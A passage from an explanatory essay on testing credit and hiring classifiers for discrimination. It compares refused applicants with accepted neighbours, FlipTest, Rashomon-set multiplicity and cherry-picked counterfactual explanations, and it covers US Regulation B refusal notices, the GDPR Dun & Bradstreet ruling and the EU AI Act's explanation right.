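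Exact pairings change a lot from one sample to another, so in practice a neural network is trained to turn records from one group into realistic records from the other while changing them as little as possible. The network can itself cause flips, where the classifier decides differently for a record and its counterpart. In a test with two identical groups and a deliberately erratic classifier, it produced 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, so a small flipset may come from the network rather than from any difference in how the classifier treats the groups.

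In their main test, Black and colleagues deliberately included a proxy for race in a classifier trained on Chicago arrest records. The classifier predicted whether someone would be involved in a shooting, using only age and the number of previous drug arrests. The proxy was drug arrests, which were somewhat more frequent among Black people. Of the 3,683 Black people the classifier marked as high-risk, 1,290 had a white counterpart marked as low-risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low-risk, only 4 had a white counterpart marked as high-risk. Drug arrests came first in both rankings, even though the classifier gave more weight to age.

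FlipTest can also find a problem that doesn't show in overall rates. Another classifier was trained to hire men and women at similar rates, and it hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. But among 10,000 women, 715 did worse than their male counterparts and 1,215 did better. Those who did worse tended to have short hair and more work experience than the average woman. The classifier had learned to hire more women by favouring long hair, so it rejected experienced women with short hair.

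On law school records, FlipTest found 835 Black applicants who did worse than their white counterparts, and a causal model found 811. Black and colleagues call the results nearly identical, but the applicants in FlipTest's flipset tended to have higher grades and test scores, so the two methods didn't always pick out the same people. The classifier used race directly, which would make both methods more likely to find a difference.

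FlipTest can detect proxies that the protected attribute doesn't cause. Suppose a lender considers where an applicant's grandparents lived. The applicant's race can't have affected that, so a causal model that changes the applicant's race won't change the grandparents' address. FlipTest compares the groups' observed data, so it can pick up the difference. Black and colleagues point out that the law on indirect discrimination in many countries doesn't require a causal link to the protected attribute.

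But FlipTest makes its own assumption, that the pairing with the smallest total difference between paired people shows who corresponds to whom. This is doubtful when the groups are very different. Among the people in Chicago whose true risk was high, the white people were all fairly young, while the Black people's ages varied more. FlipTest had to pair some older Black people with younger white people. In many of these pairs, the classifier marked the younger person as high-risk, so the older Black people seemed to have an advantage.

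### When a proxy is a good reason

Even a convincing constructed comparator doesn't prove that a refusal was unjustified. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe their results as *prima facie* evidence, which the decision-maker needs to answer. The simulated bank can reasonably answer that salaries and savings help to show who can repay a loan, and that lending to people who can't may bankrupt them or the bank. An employer would find it much harder to defend choosing people by hair length.

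Work experience falls in between. It is relevant to most jobs, but Black and colleagues note that using it may not be justified if women have less of it because of earlier discrimination. An investigator therefore has to ask both whether an attribute is useful and why the groups differ on it.

FlipTest illustrates the choice of comparator with a simulation in which people in one group have three earlier arrests on average and people in the other have one. A classifier uses only the number of arrests to predict who will reoffend. Comparing people with the same number of arrests reveals no unequal treatment. FlipTest instead pairs people who have two to four arrests with people from the other group who have one, and finds 2,572 out of 10,000 who do worse than their counterparts and none who do better. Comparing people with equal numbers of arrests makes sense if arrests are a good measure of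 the risk of reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, FlipTest's comparison may be fairer.

With a causal model, an investigator can accept some effects of a protected attribute and reject others. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes such "path-specific" methods, which follow the influence of race along each path through the diagram and allow only the effects on paths that someone has judged fair. For the woman with a salary of 85,000, sex affects the loan through her salary, and also through a smaller direct effect on her balance. The answer depends on which of these the investigator corrects:

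| What the investigator corrects | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | Refused |
| Only the direct effect on her balance | 85,000 | 26,165 | 215,825 | Refused |
| All the effects of sex | 100,796 | 30,904 | 255,316 | Accepted |

If the bank may rely on her salary regardless of why she earns that amount, her sex doesn't explain the refusal. Otherwise, she has a case that it does. The bank could argue that it isn't responsible for what other employers pay women, and that she would have to repay the loan from her real salary, not the one she would have had as a man. She could reply that the bank's formula makes the same discrimination harm her twice, first by lowering her salary and then by denying her the loan.

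## When a difference is not what drove the decision

The woman and the bank in the last example disagree about fairness, but they agree on which attributes decided her loan because the formula is known. An investigator who has only a file of decisions must infer those attributes from the neighbours, and may infer the wrong ones.

### The argument written out

The argument from neighbours to reasons goes like this:

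1. The accepted neighbours are like the refused person in everything that should matter.
2. They got the opposite decision.
3. The file records every difference between them and the refused person.
4. Therefore, at least one of the recorded differences drove the decision.

If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, two people can get different outputs only if their inputs differ. A complete list of the differences between a refused person and the accepted people must therefore include whatever drove the decision, however dissimilar they are. Choosing similar people shortens the list and supports the claim that the remaining differences were bad reasons for a refusal.

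### Neighbours who are not similar enough

Even close neighbours may differ in ways that should matter. Qureshi and colleagues planted such a difference in the Adult census file by relabelling 80% of the divorced people with high incomes as having low incomes. Divorce was then the reason for those bad outcomes, but marital status is related to sex in this file, so someone comparing women with men could attribute the outcomes to sex.

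The unweighted gap between similar women and men hardly changed, but the gap weighted by propensity scores fell, mainly among people whose other attributes were typical of women. A decision tree that described who was treated worst also stopped using sex once it had separated out the divorced people. Weighting can therefore remove some false reasons, but only if it includes the right attributes. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining gap may come from attributes they left out.

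There is a better reply when an accepted neighbour is *less* qualified than the refused person. In the six-person table, e2 had less education than the queried person and still got a plus. This difference makes the queried person's minus harder to justify.

### A score just below the cut-off

Two people can get different decisions even when their scores are almost identical. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to five times their years in the job, and accepts anyone who scores at least 100. A Black applicant who earns 59,000 and has eight years in the job scores 99 and is refused. A white applicant who earns 60,000 and has also been in the job for eight years scores 100 and gets the loan.

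If incomes from 55,000 to 65,000 are grouped into one band in the investigator's file, the records of the refused applicant and the accepted one differ only in race. Race then appears to be the only reason for the refusal, although the lender's formula doesn't use it.

The lender can fairly say that every cut-off separates some people who are nearly the same. The investigator can reply that the applicant is affected by the decision, not the score, and that even a tiny difference needs an explanation. To find the right explanation, the investigator needs the exact incomes and preferably the scores.

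Comparing scores can also reveal discrimination that comparing decisions would miss. Suppose the lender subtracted five points from every Black applicant's score. The lender would refuse a Black applicant who would otherwise score 80 with or without the deduction, so changing the race on that person's form would raise the score by five points but leave the decision the same.

### An attribute missing from the file

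Now suppose the classifier also uses missed payments, but the investigator's file has no column for them. The refused applicant has missed three payments and the accepted neighbours have missed none. If the only recorded difference is race, the comparison again gives the wrong reason.

This objection is hard to answer when a person, such as a landlord, made the decision, because they may have reacted to anything, including an applicant's tone of voice. A classifier can use only its inputs, so the investigator can ask for a list of them and check that the file includes them all.

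The investigator can also test for a missing column without the list. The copying used in NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, can serve as the test. If the lender reruns the applicant's stored record with every value in the investigator's file copied from the neighbour, and the classifier still refuses, it must be using something that isn't in the file. (The exception is a classifier that decides partly at random.)

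### A lender who uses only postcode

Even when every difference is on record, the argument shows only that at least one of them mattered. Consider a classifier with a single rule, which refuses everyone in the north of a city and accepts everyone in the south. A refused applicant has these five accepted neighbours:

| Person | Postcode | Race | Job | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | North | Black | Permanent | 30,000 to 40,000 | − |
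| Neighbour 1 | South | White | Permanent | 30,000 to 40,000 | + |
| Neighbour 2 | South | White | Permanent | 40,000 to 50,000 | + |
| Neighbour 3 | South | White | Temporary | 30,000 to 40,000 | + |
| Neighbour 4 | South | White | Permanent | 30,000 to 40,000 | + |
| Neighbour 5 | South | White | Temporary | 30,000 to 40,000 | + |

All five neighbours differ from the applicant in postcode and race. Two differ in job and one in income. Counting these differences therefore gives postcode and race as joint reasons. Waller and colleagues' argument graph and cohort Shapley values give the same result.

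A lender who refused every Black applicant and ignored postcode would have made the same six decisions, so no calculation on these records can distinguish the two lenders. Decisions on similar Black applicants from the south or white applicants from the north could help distinguish them, but a segregated city may have few of either.

### Changing one value at a time

An investigator who can run the classifier can create the two missing people. One is the applicant with only the race changed, and the other is the applicant with only the postcode changed. Together with the applicant and neighbour 1, they cover all four combinations:

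| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Refused (on file) | Accepted (tested) |
| White | Refused (tested) | Accepted (on file) |

Changing the postcode reverses the decision for both races, and changing the race never does. The classifier therefore uses postcode, and race has no direct effect for someone with this job and income. We need to test both combinations because a change can contribute to a decision without being enough to reverse it.

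But this test can't show whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the north, and only 100 of 1,000 white applicants do. The lender refuses 90% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones, yet changing the race on all 2,000 forms wouldn't change any decision, because each person's postcode would stay the same.

Investigating the proxy requires checking how race and postcode are related, and whether postcode predicts repayment among people with similar finances. If the people involved can agree on a causal model, they could use it to change the postcode along with the race. The original comparison gave the false impression that race might be an input, but it also pointed to a connection that testing race alone would miss.

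### Different samples and different numbers of neighbours

In a less segregated city, the reasons depend on who happens to be in the file. Suppose 5% of the accepted people with a similar job and income are Black, and the distance measure ignores race. The chance that five accepted neighbours are all white is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and race then ties with postcode as the top reason. In the other 23% of samples, at least one neighbour is Black, so postcode is the only top reason.

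| Accepted neighbours | Race wrongly ties with postcode | Two separate samples give different top reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 35% |
| 20 | 36% | 46% |
| 50 | 8% | 14% |

Investigators find the right answer more often with 20 neighbours than with five, but two investigators with different samples also disagree more often. With five, they usually agree because both wrongly include race in their answer. Getting the same reason from a second sample is therefore weak evidence that the reason is right.

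Using 50 neighbours would work better here, but real files may not contain 50 accepted people who are similar enough to the person refused, and a large neighbourhood can hide a local bias.

### Models that are equally accurate

A lender could usually choose among many models that predict about equally well. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Two models in the set can make different decisions about the same person.

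The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often give conflicting scores for the importance of attributes. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a model's initial random weights tend to affect explanations more than other random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The apparent reasons for an applicant's refusal can therefore depend partly on those initial weights.

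*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how this affects changes that would reverse a refusal. One experiment used German credit records and 24 linear models with similar accuracy. It covered applicants whom at least half the models refused, and it limited how far the changes could move them.

| What had to be possible within the limit | Success rate |
|---|---|
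| A change that satisfies one model, averaged over the models | 92.5% |
| A change for every model, which may differ between models | 64.4% |
| A single change that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% comes from people for whom satisfying at least one model took a bigger change than the limit allowed. When each model could be satisfied separately within the limit, a single change satisfied all of them in about 89% of cases (57.2/64.4). That is less alarming than the overall drop, but it doesn't show that the reasons for refusal were the same across models, because a single change can alter many attributes at once. With a higher limit, Jabbari's algorithm found a change that satisfied all 24 models for 99.7% of people.

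Changes that work on the models used to find them can still fail on new ones. With neural networks and the same credit records, Jabbari's algorithm found changes for 94% of people that worked on all 12 networks used in the search. Only 20% had a change that also worked on all of another 50 networks. A change is less likely to work on 50 networks than on 12, but a drop this large suggests that the changes were partly tailored to the original 12.

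Someone investigating a past refusal can ignore models the lender didn't use, unless the lender presents the reason as a fact about the applicant.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents three ways to make good models agree more: correcting training labels that none of the good models can predict, repairing local biases using separate data, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree about similar people. These methods reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. But more agreement doesn't necessarily mean less discrimination, because the models can all refuse everyone in the north of the city.

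### How often explanation methods disagree

Explanations can vary even when the model and the applicant stay the same. In the largest test of this, *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared ten ways of finding changes that reverse a decision, along with two other explanation methods. The test covered 40 datasets, with two classifiers for each and 200 cases per classifier, which gave 192,000 explanations.

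One example is a 26-year-old widow from the Adult file, recorded as Native American or Alaskan. The classifier predicted that she had a low income. Nine of the ten methods found a change that would reverse the prediction. Four changed her race but not her sex, two changed her sex but not her race, and three changed neither.

The basic version of NICE returned a real neighbour, a 43-year-old Black woman with a capital gain of 8,614 who also differed from the refused person in working hours and country of origin. The short-list version copied only her capital gain, and that was enough to change the decision. The difference in race was therefore unnecessary, although changing race alone might also have worked.

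On average, 99.6% of attributes were missing from at least one of the ten methods' explanations, so someone free to choose the method could nearly always avoid mentioning race. This figure overstates the disagreement between methods, because any short list leaves out most attributes. The short-list version of NICE changed about 15% of attributes on average, so it alone left out about 85%.

When two methods both returned the nearest accepted person almost unaltered, only 3% to 5% of the attributes listed by one were missing from the other's list. But about 62% of the attributes listed by the short-list version of NICE were missing from SEDC's explanations. SEDC also looks for short lists, but it replaces values with averages or the most common category instead of copying a neighbour's. The choice of neighbour therefore made little difference in the first pair, while different ways of building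 a short list can lead to very different reasons.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) similarly found widely varying explanations when it applied ten algorithms to one person in an Australian credit file. One response is to give applicants more than one explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which helped popularize this kind of explanation, argues that showing several diverse changes may be more helpful than showing only the smallest one. If the widow had seen all nine explanations, she would at least have known that race and sex appeared in some of them and needed testing.

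### Who chooses the explanation

A lender who has several valid explanations may prefer the least embarrassing one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations that highlight only a few attributes give decision-makers unchecked power. Slack and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a developer could train a model whose explanations look fair to auditors, even though it gives some groups a much easier route to acceptance.

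*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor can tell when a lender has chosen its explanation selectively. In the paper's example, a lender tells a refused woman that she would have been accepted with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender doesn't mention that the classifier would also have accepted her if her record had said she was a man.

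They found that such selection is hard to detect, even for an auditor with the code and the lender's stated rule for choosing explanations. Random variation in the explanations was often larger than the effect of leaving out sensitive attributes. In one test on the Adult file, the first ten explanations were consistent with the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 were not, so a small audit can miss selection that a larger one would catch. The lender may also have tried other methods without disclosing them.

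Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect selective explanations afterwards. An auditor who can run the classifier can also ignore the lender's explanation and test directly whether sex affects the classifier's decisions. The refused woman can't do this, so selective explanations are a bigger problem for her than for the auditor.

### Whether people notice an unfair reason

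An accurate list of reasons is of little use if people don't recognize the unfair ones. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people in the United States. Each participant saw loan applications with a model's predictions and judged whether the borrowers would repay on time. The model predicted that three in five men would repay on time, but only two in five women.

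The loans were real, but Goyal and colleagues added either the applicant's gender or the college they attended. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, which made college a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction.

| Attribute shown | Effect of the chart on noticing unfairness | Effect of the chart on participants' own decisions |
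|---|---|---|
| Gender | More likely to notice | Less equal treatment of women and men |
| College | No significant effect | Less equal treatment of women and men |

The charts made participants accept fewer women in both cases, even though those who saw gender on the chart were more likely to recognize the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalize a biased prediction instead of challenging it. The charts also made participants more accurate, but the added data linked being a woman to late repayment, so following the model's bias could improve their scores.

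After the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Without the charts, participants who learned both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions didn't become significantly more equal. When participants also had the charts, such disclosures made them more aware of proxy bias and made their decisions fairer.

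None of these participants compared a refused applicant with accepted neighbours. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dodge and others in which explanations of individual cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped participants notice that a model treated some cases less fairly than others. Readers who see both race and postcode in a list might likewise notice a connection they would miss if they saw only postcode, but they would still need to know that the classifier may not have used race.

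## Comparison-based reasons in refusal notices and discrimination claims

Lenders in the United States must give reasons for refusing an applicant, and one official way to choose those reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In the EU, people can demand an explanation of many automated decisions. Anyone who wants to claim discrimination must also show how the decision-maker treats other people, and American and European law differ on which comparisons count.

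### How far below the people who just passed

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, according to the rule's text as reproduced in a post on the bankers' forum BankersOnline.

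The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation of it. *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose its reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 98, and the lender averages the points of everyone who scored from 98 to 102:

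| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Income | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| Payment history | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total** | **65** | **100** | **35** |

Payment history is the first reason because it has the largest gap, and length of residence is the second. The lender could add income, since the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

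The other method uses the average for all applicants. If those averages were 40, 36 and 25, the gaps would be 20, 1 and 15, and length of residence would come first. Both methods are acceptable, as is any other that gives substantially similar results to either, so a lender has some choice over which reason to list first.

An applicant who addresses these reasons may still be refused. If the applicant reached the average on both payment history and length of residence, the total would be 32 + 35 + 30 = 97, one point short of passing.

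### When the nearest accepted applicant suggests something else

The people just above the pass mark resemble the refused applicant's accepted neighbours in one way, because they got the opposite decision. But the lender selects them by their total score, and people with the same total can be very different. Suppose they come in two types:

| | Length of residence | Income | Payment history | Total |
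|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 35 | 10 | 65 |
| Half of those who just passed | 54 | 38 | 8 | 100 |
| The other half | 10 | 38 | 52 | 100 |

The averages are still 32, 38 and 30, so payment history is still the main reason. But the accepted people most like the applicant have a slightly *worse* payment history than the applicant does. (Their differences from the applicant add up to 39 points, compared with 55 for the others.) Compared with these closest matches, the applicant falls short mainly on length of residence.

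Neither reason is false, because the applicant needs 33 more points and they could come from either factor. But a lender that took its reasons from a comparison with the nearest accepted applicant would have to check that those reasons were similar enough to the ones an official method produces. In this example, the top reason would match the one from the comparison with all applicants, but the second wouldn't.

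Both official methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In a model where factors interact, the lender first has to divide the score among them, and different ways of dividing it can produce different reasons.

### What a refusal notice can leave out

The CFPB requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored, so the notice has to be true to the model in the sense used earlier. An attribute the classifier never used doesn't belong in the notice, even if it separates the applicant from every accepted neighbour. If a person made the decision, the reasons have to come from what that person reviewed.

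A lender also can't omit a principal reason just because it looks odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. By the same rule, if a lender's system scored race and race was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender would have to disclose it.

Proxies are much easier to hide. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender that refuses everyone in the north of a city could presumably give the applicant's address as the reason. That reason would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that most of the people refused for it were Black.

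### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information has to include.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency didn't make the final decision, but under an earlier ruling, a score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

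Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. If the list included each person's attributes, it could be used to compare her with similar people.

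The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data, however complicated its system was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The explanation has to make clear which of her data the agency used and how, so that she can contest the result.

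The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender could build from an accepted neighbour's values. It would give the applicant more information than an American notice, which can list "length of residence" as a reason without stating how many more years would have been enough. But the Court didn't say which change a company has to report when several would reverse the refusal, so a lender could still choose one that doesn't involve race or sex.

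In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used to assess creditworthiness or recruit staff. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision wasn't fully automated, so it can help someone whose application a bank employee refused after looking at a score.

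Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable. None of the listed exceptions mentions Article 86. But the timetable postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit and recruitment systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that, until then, its credit system is not high-risk and Article 86 does not require it to explain a refusal.

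Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this means a bank that keeps its 2025 classifier unchanged may never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting one.

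### People in a comparable situation

An explanation may give an applicant reason to suspect discrimination, but a claim needs a comparator. Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on a ground such as race or sex, than another person is, has been or *would* be treated in a comparable situation. The word "would" allows the comparator to be hypothetical.

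A court can only infer how a landlord would have treated this imaginary person, but an investigator with access to a classifier can change the race on the applicant's record and run the classifier again. Without access, real neighbours are the best evidence. In the six-person table, e3 is an actual comparator. If e3 were missing, e2, who got a plus with less education, would still suggest how a white person with the applicant's degree would have fared.

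People can be in a comparable situation without being identical. Which similarities matter depends on the benefit in question, and for a loan they would include income and debts. The legal test is therefore like a distance measure whose weights come from the purpose of the decision, not from the lender's past decisions.

The Court of Justice's 2015 CHEZ judgment shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. An electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, too high for customers to read easily, and at normal height elsewhere. Comparing customers only within that district would have shown no difference in treatment. The Court instead treated all the company's customers in the town as comparable. An investigator can apply the same reasoning to a classifier by calculating similarity without any attribute whose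 use is in dispute.

In the EU, a neighbour comparison can help a complainant shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker, much as paired testing does. But no particular difference in refusal rates shifts the burden automatically, and the decision-maker will probably question the choice of attributes and the number of neighbours. It helps if the complainant can show that other reasonable choices give the same result.

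### Direct and indirect discrimination

A claim of indirect discrimination requires a different comparison. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with other people, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

| | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
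|---|---|---|
| Whom to compare | The applicant and someone in a comparable situation without the protected characteristic | The groups to whom the rule applies |
| What to look for | Worse treatment because of that characteristic | A particular disadvantage for one group |
| Main risk in the comparison | Leaving out a relevant difference | Matching on the disputed attribute, which hides its effect |
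| The lender's usual answer | The characteristic had nothing to do with it | The rule is justified |

For the lender that uses only postcode, changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, so this test shows no direct discrimination. But the lender refuses 90% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, which is strong evidence of indirect discrimination, and it would have to justify using postcode.

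Direct and indirect discrimination can overlap. In CHEZ, the Court said that placing electricity meters high up could amount to direct discrimination if the company had done so for reasons related to ethnic origin. The same would apply to a lender that chose postcode as an input *because* it kept Black applicants out. Comparing a refused applicant with similar accepted applicants can't reveal that motive, though the lender's internal emails might.

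The woman with a salary of 85,000 faces a similar choice. If she claimed direct discrimination, the bank would probably insist on comparing her with a man on the same salary and balance. Her constructed male counterpart fits an indirect claim better, because comparing her with him helps to explain how the formula passes on a disadvantage from the labour market.

### Fewer comparisons count in the United States

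Regulation B defines discriminating against an applicant as treating them "less favorably than other applicants", according to the text in the legal database Lexaris. A comparison with a similar accepted person fits this definition well. Whether discrimination claims can rely on comparisons between whole groups is now in doubt.

The CFPB's online copy of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, summarizes a final rule of 22 April 2026. The rule removed the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability. NCLC describes this as liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no changes to refusal notices. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer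 Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Under this rule, refusal rates of 90% and 10% wouldn't be enough for a claim against the postcode lender under the federal credit law. The applicant would need evidence that the lender intended to use postcode as a stand-in for race. A neighbour comparison could still support a claim against a lender that treated Black and white applicants from the same postcode differently.

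The courts may still overturn the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

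### The neighbours' privacy

The accepted applicants used for comparison did not ask to be part of someone else's complaint, and removing their names may not keep them anonymous. In a small town, a refused applicant who sees that a 44-year-old government employee with a doctorate got a loan may know who that person is.

A counterfactual explanation reveals less about other people, because it describes an altered version of the applicant's own record. It can still contain someone else's data if the method copies values from other records. In the earlier example from the Adult file, the explanation for the young widow used a capital gain of 8,614, which came from a real woman's record. A lender could instead report a rounded figure, such as 9,000, if it also reverses the decision.

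Averages can leak information too. Suppose a lender reports that the ten people just above the pass mark averaged 30 points for payment history. The next day, one more person joins the group and the lender reports an average of 31. The newcomer must have scored 11 × 31 − 10 × 30 = 41. Larger groups and less frequent updates make it harder to learn about one person.

Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the applicant may see. A court can allow full or partial disclosure if this goes no further than the applicant needs for an effective remedy. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would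 compromise a trade secret, because the competing rights must be weighed case by case.

The judgment doesn't give CK a right to the expert's list of other scores. But a court could use the same procedure for a neighbour comparison by letting an expert see the records and report only how many similar people the lender refused in each group. Even these counts can reveal one person's result. If the lender accepted all ten men and the applicant knows that a colleague is one of them, she can tell that he got the loan.

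A decision-maker can't always cite privacy as a reason to withhold information. In its 2012 Meister judgment, the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that refusing to give any information at all could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

Equality bodies may see more than applicants do, because the amended AI Act lets them request documentation through the authority that supervises the AI system. That authority can ask the system's provider or user for it. The right to request covers documents that exist because of the Act, which won't necessarily include the file of past decisions.

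The file may also lack the protected attribute, which situation testing needs. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race and health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendments allow providers and users of any AI system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Kowalski lists the safeguards, which include replacing names with codes and deleting the data after use. The amendments don't require anyone to look for bias, so a lender that doesn't want to find it can choose not to record the protected attribute.
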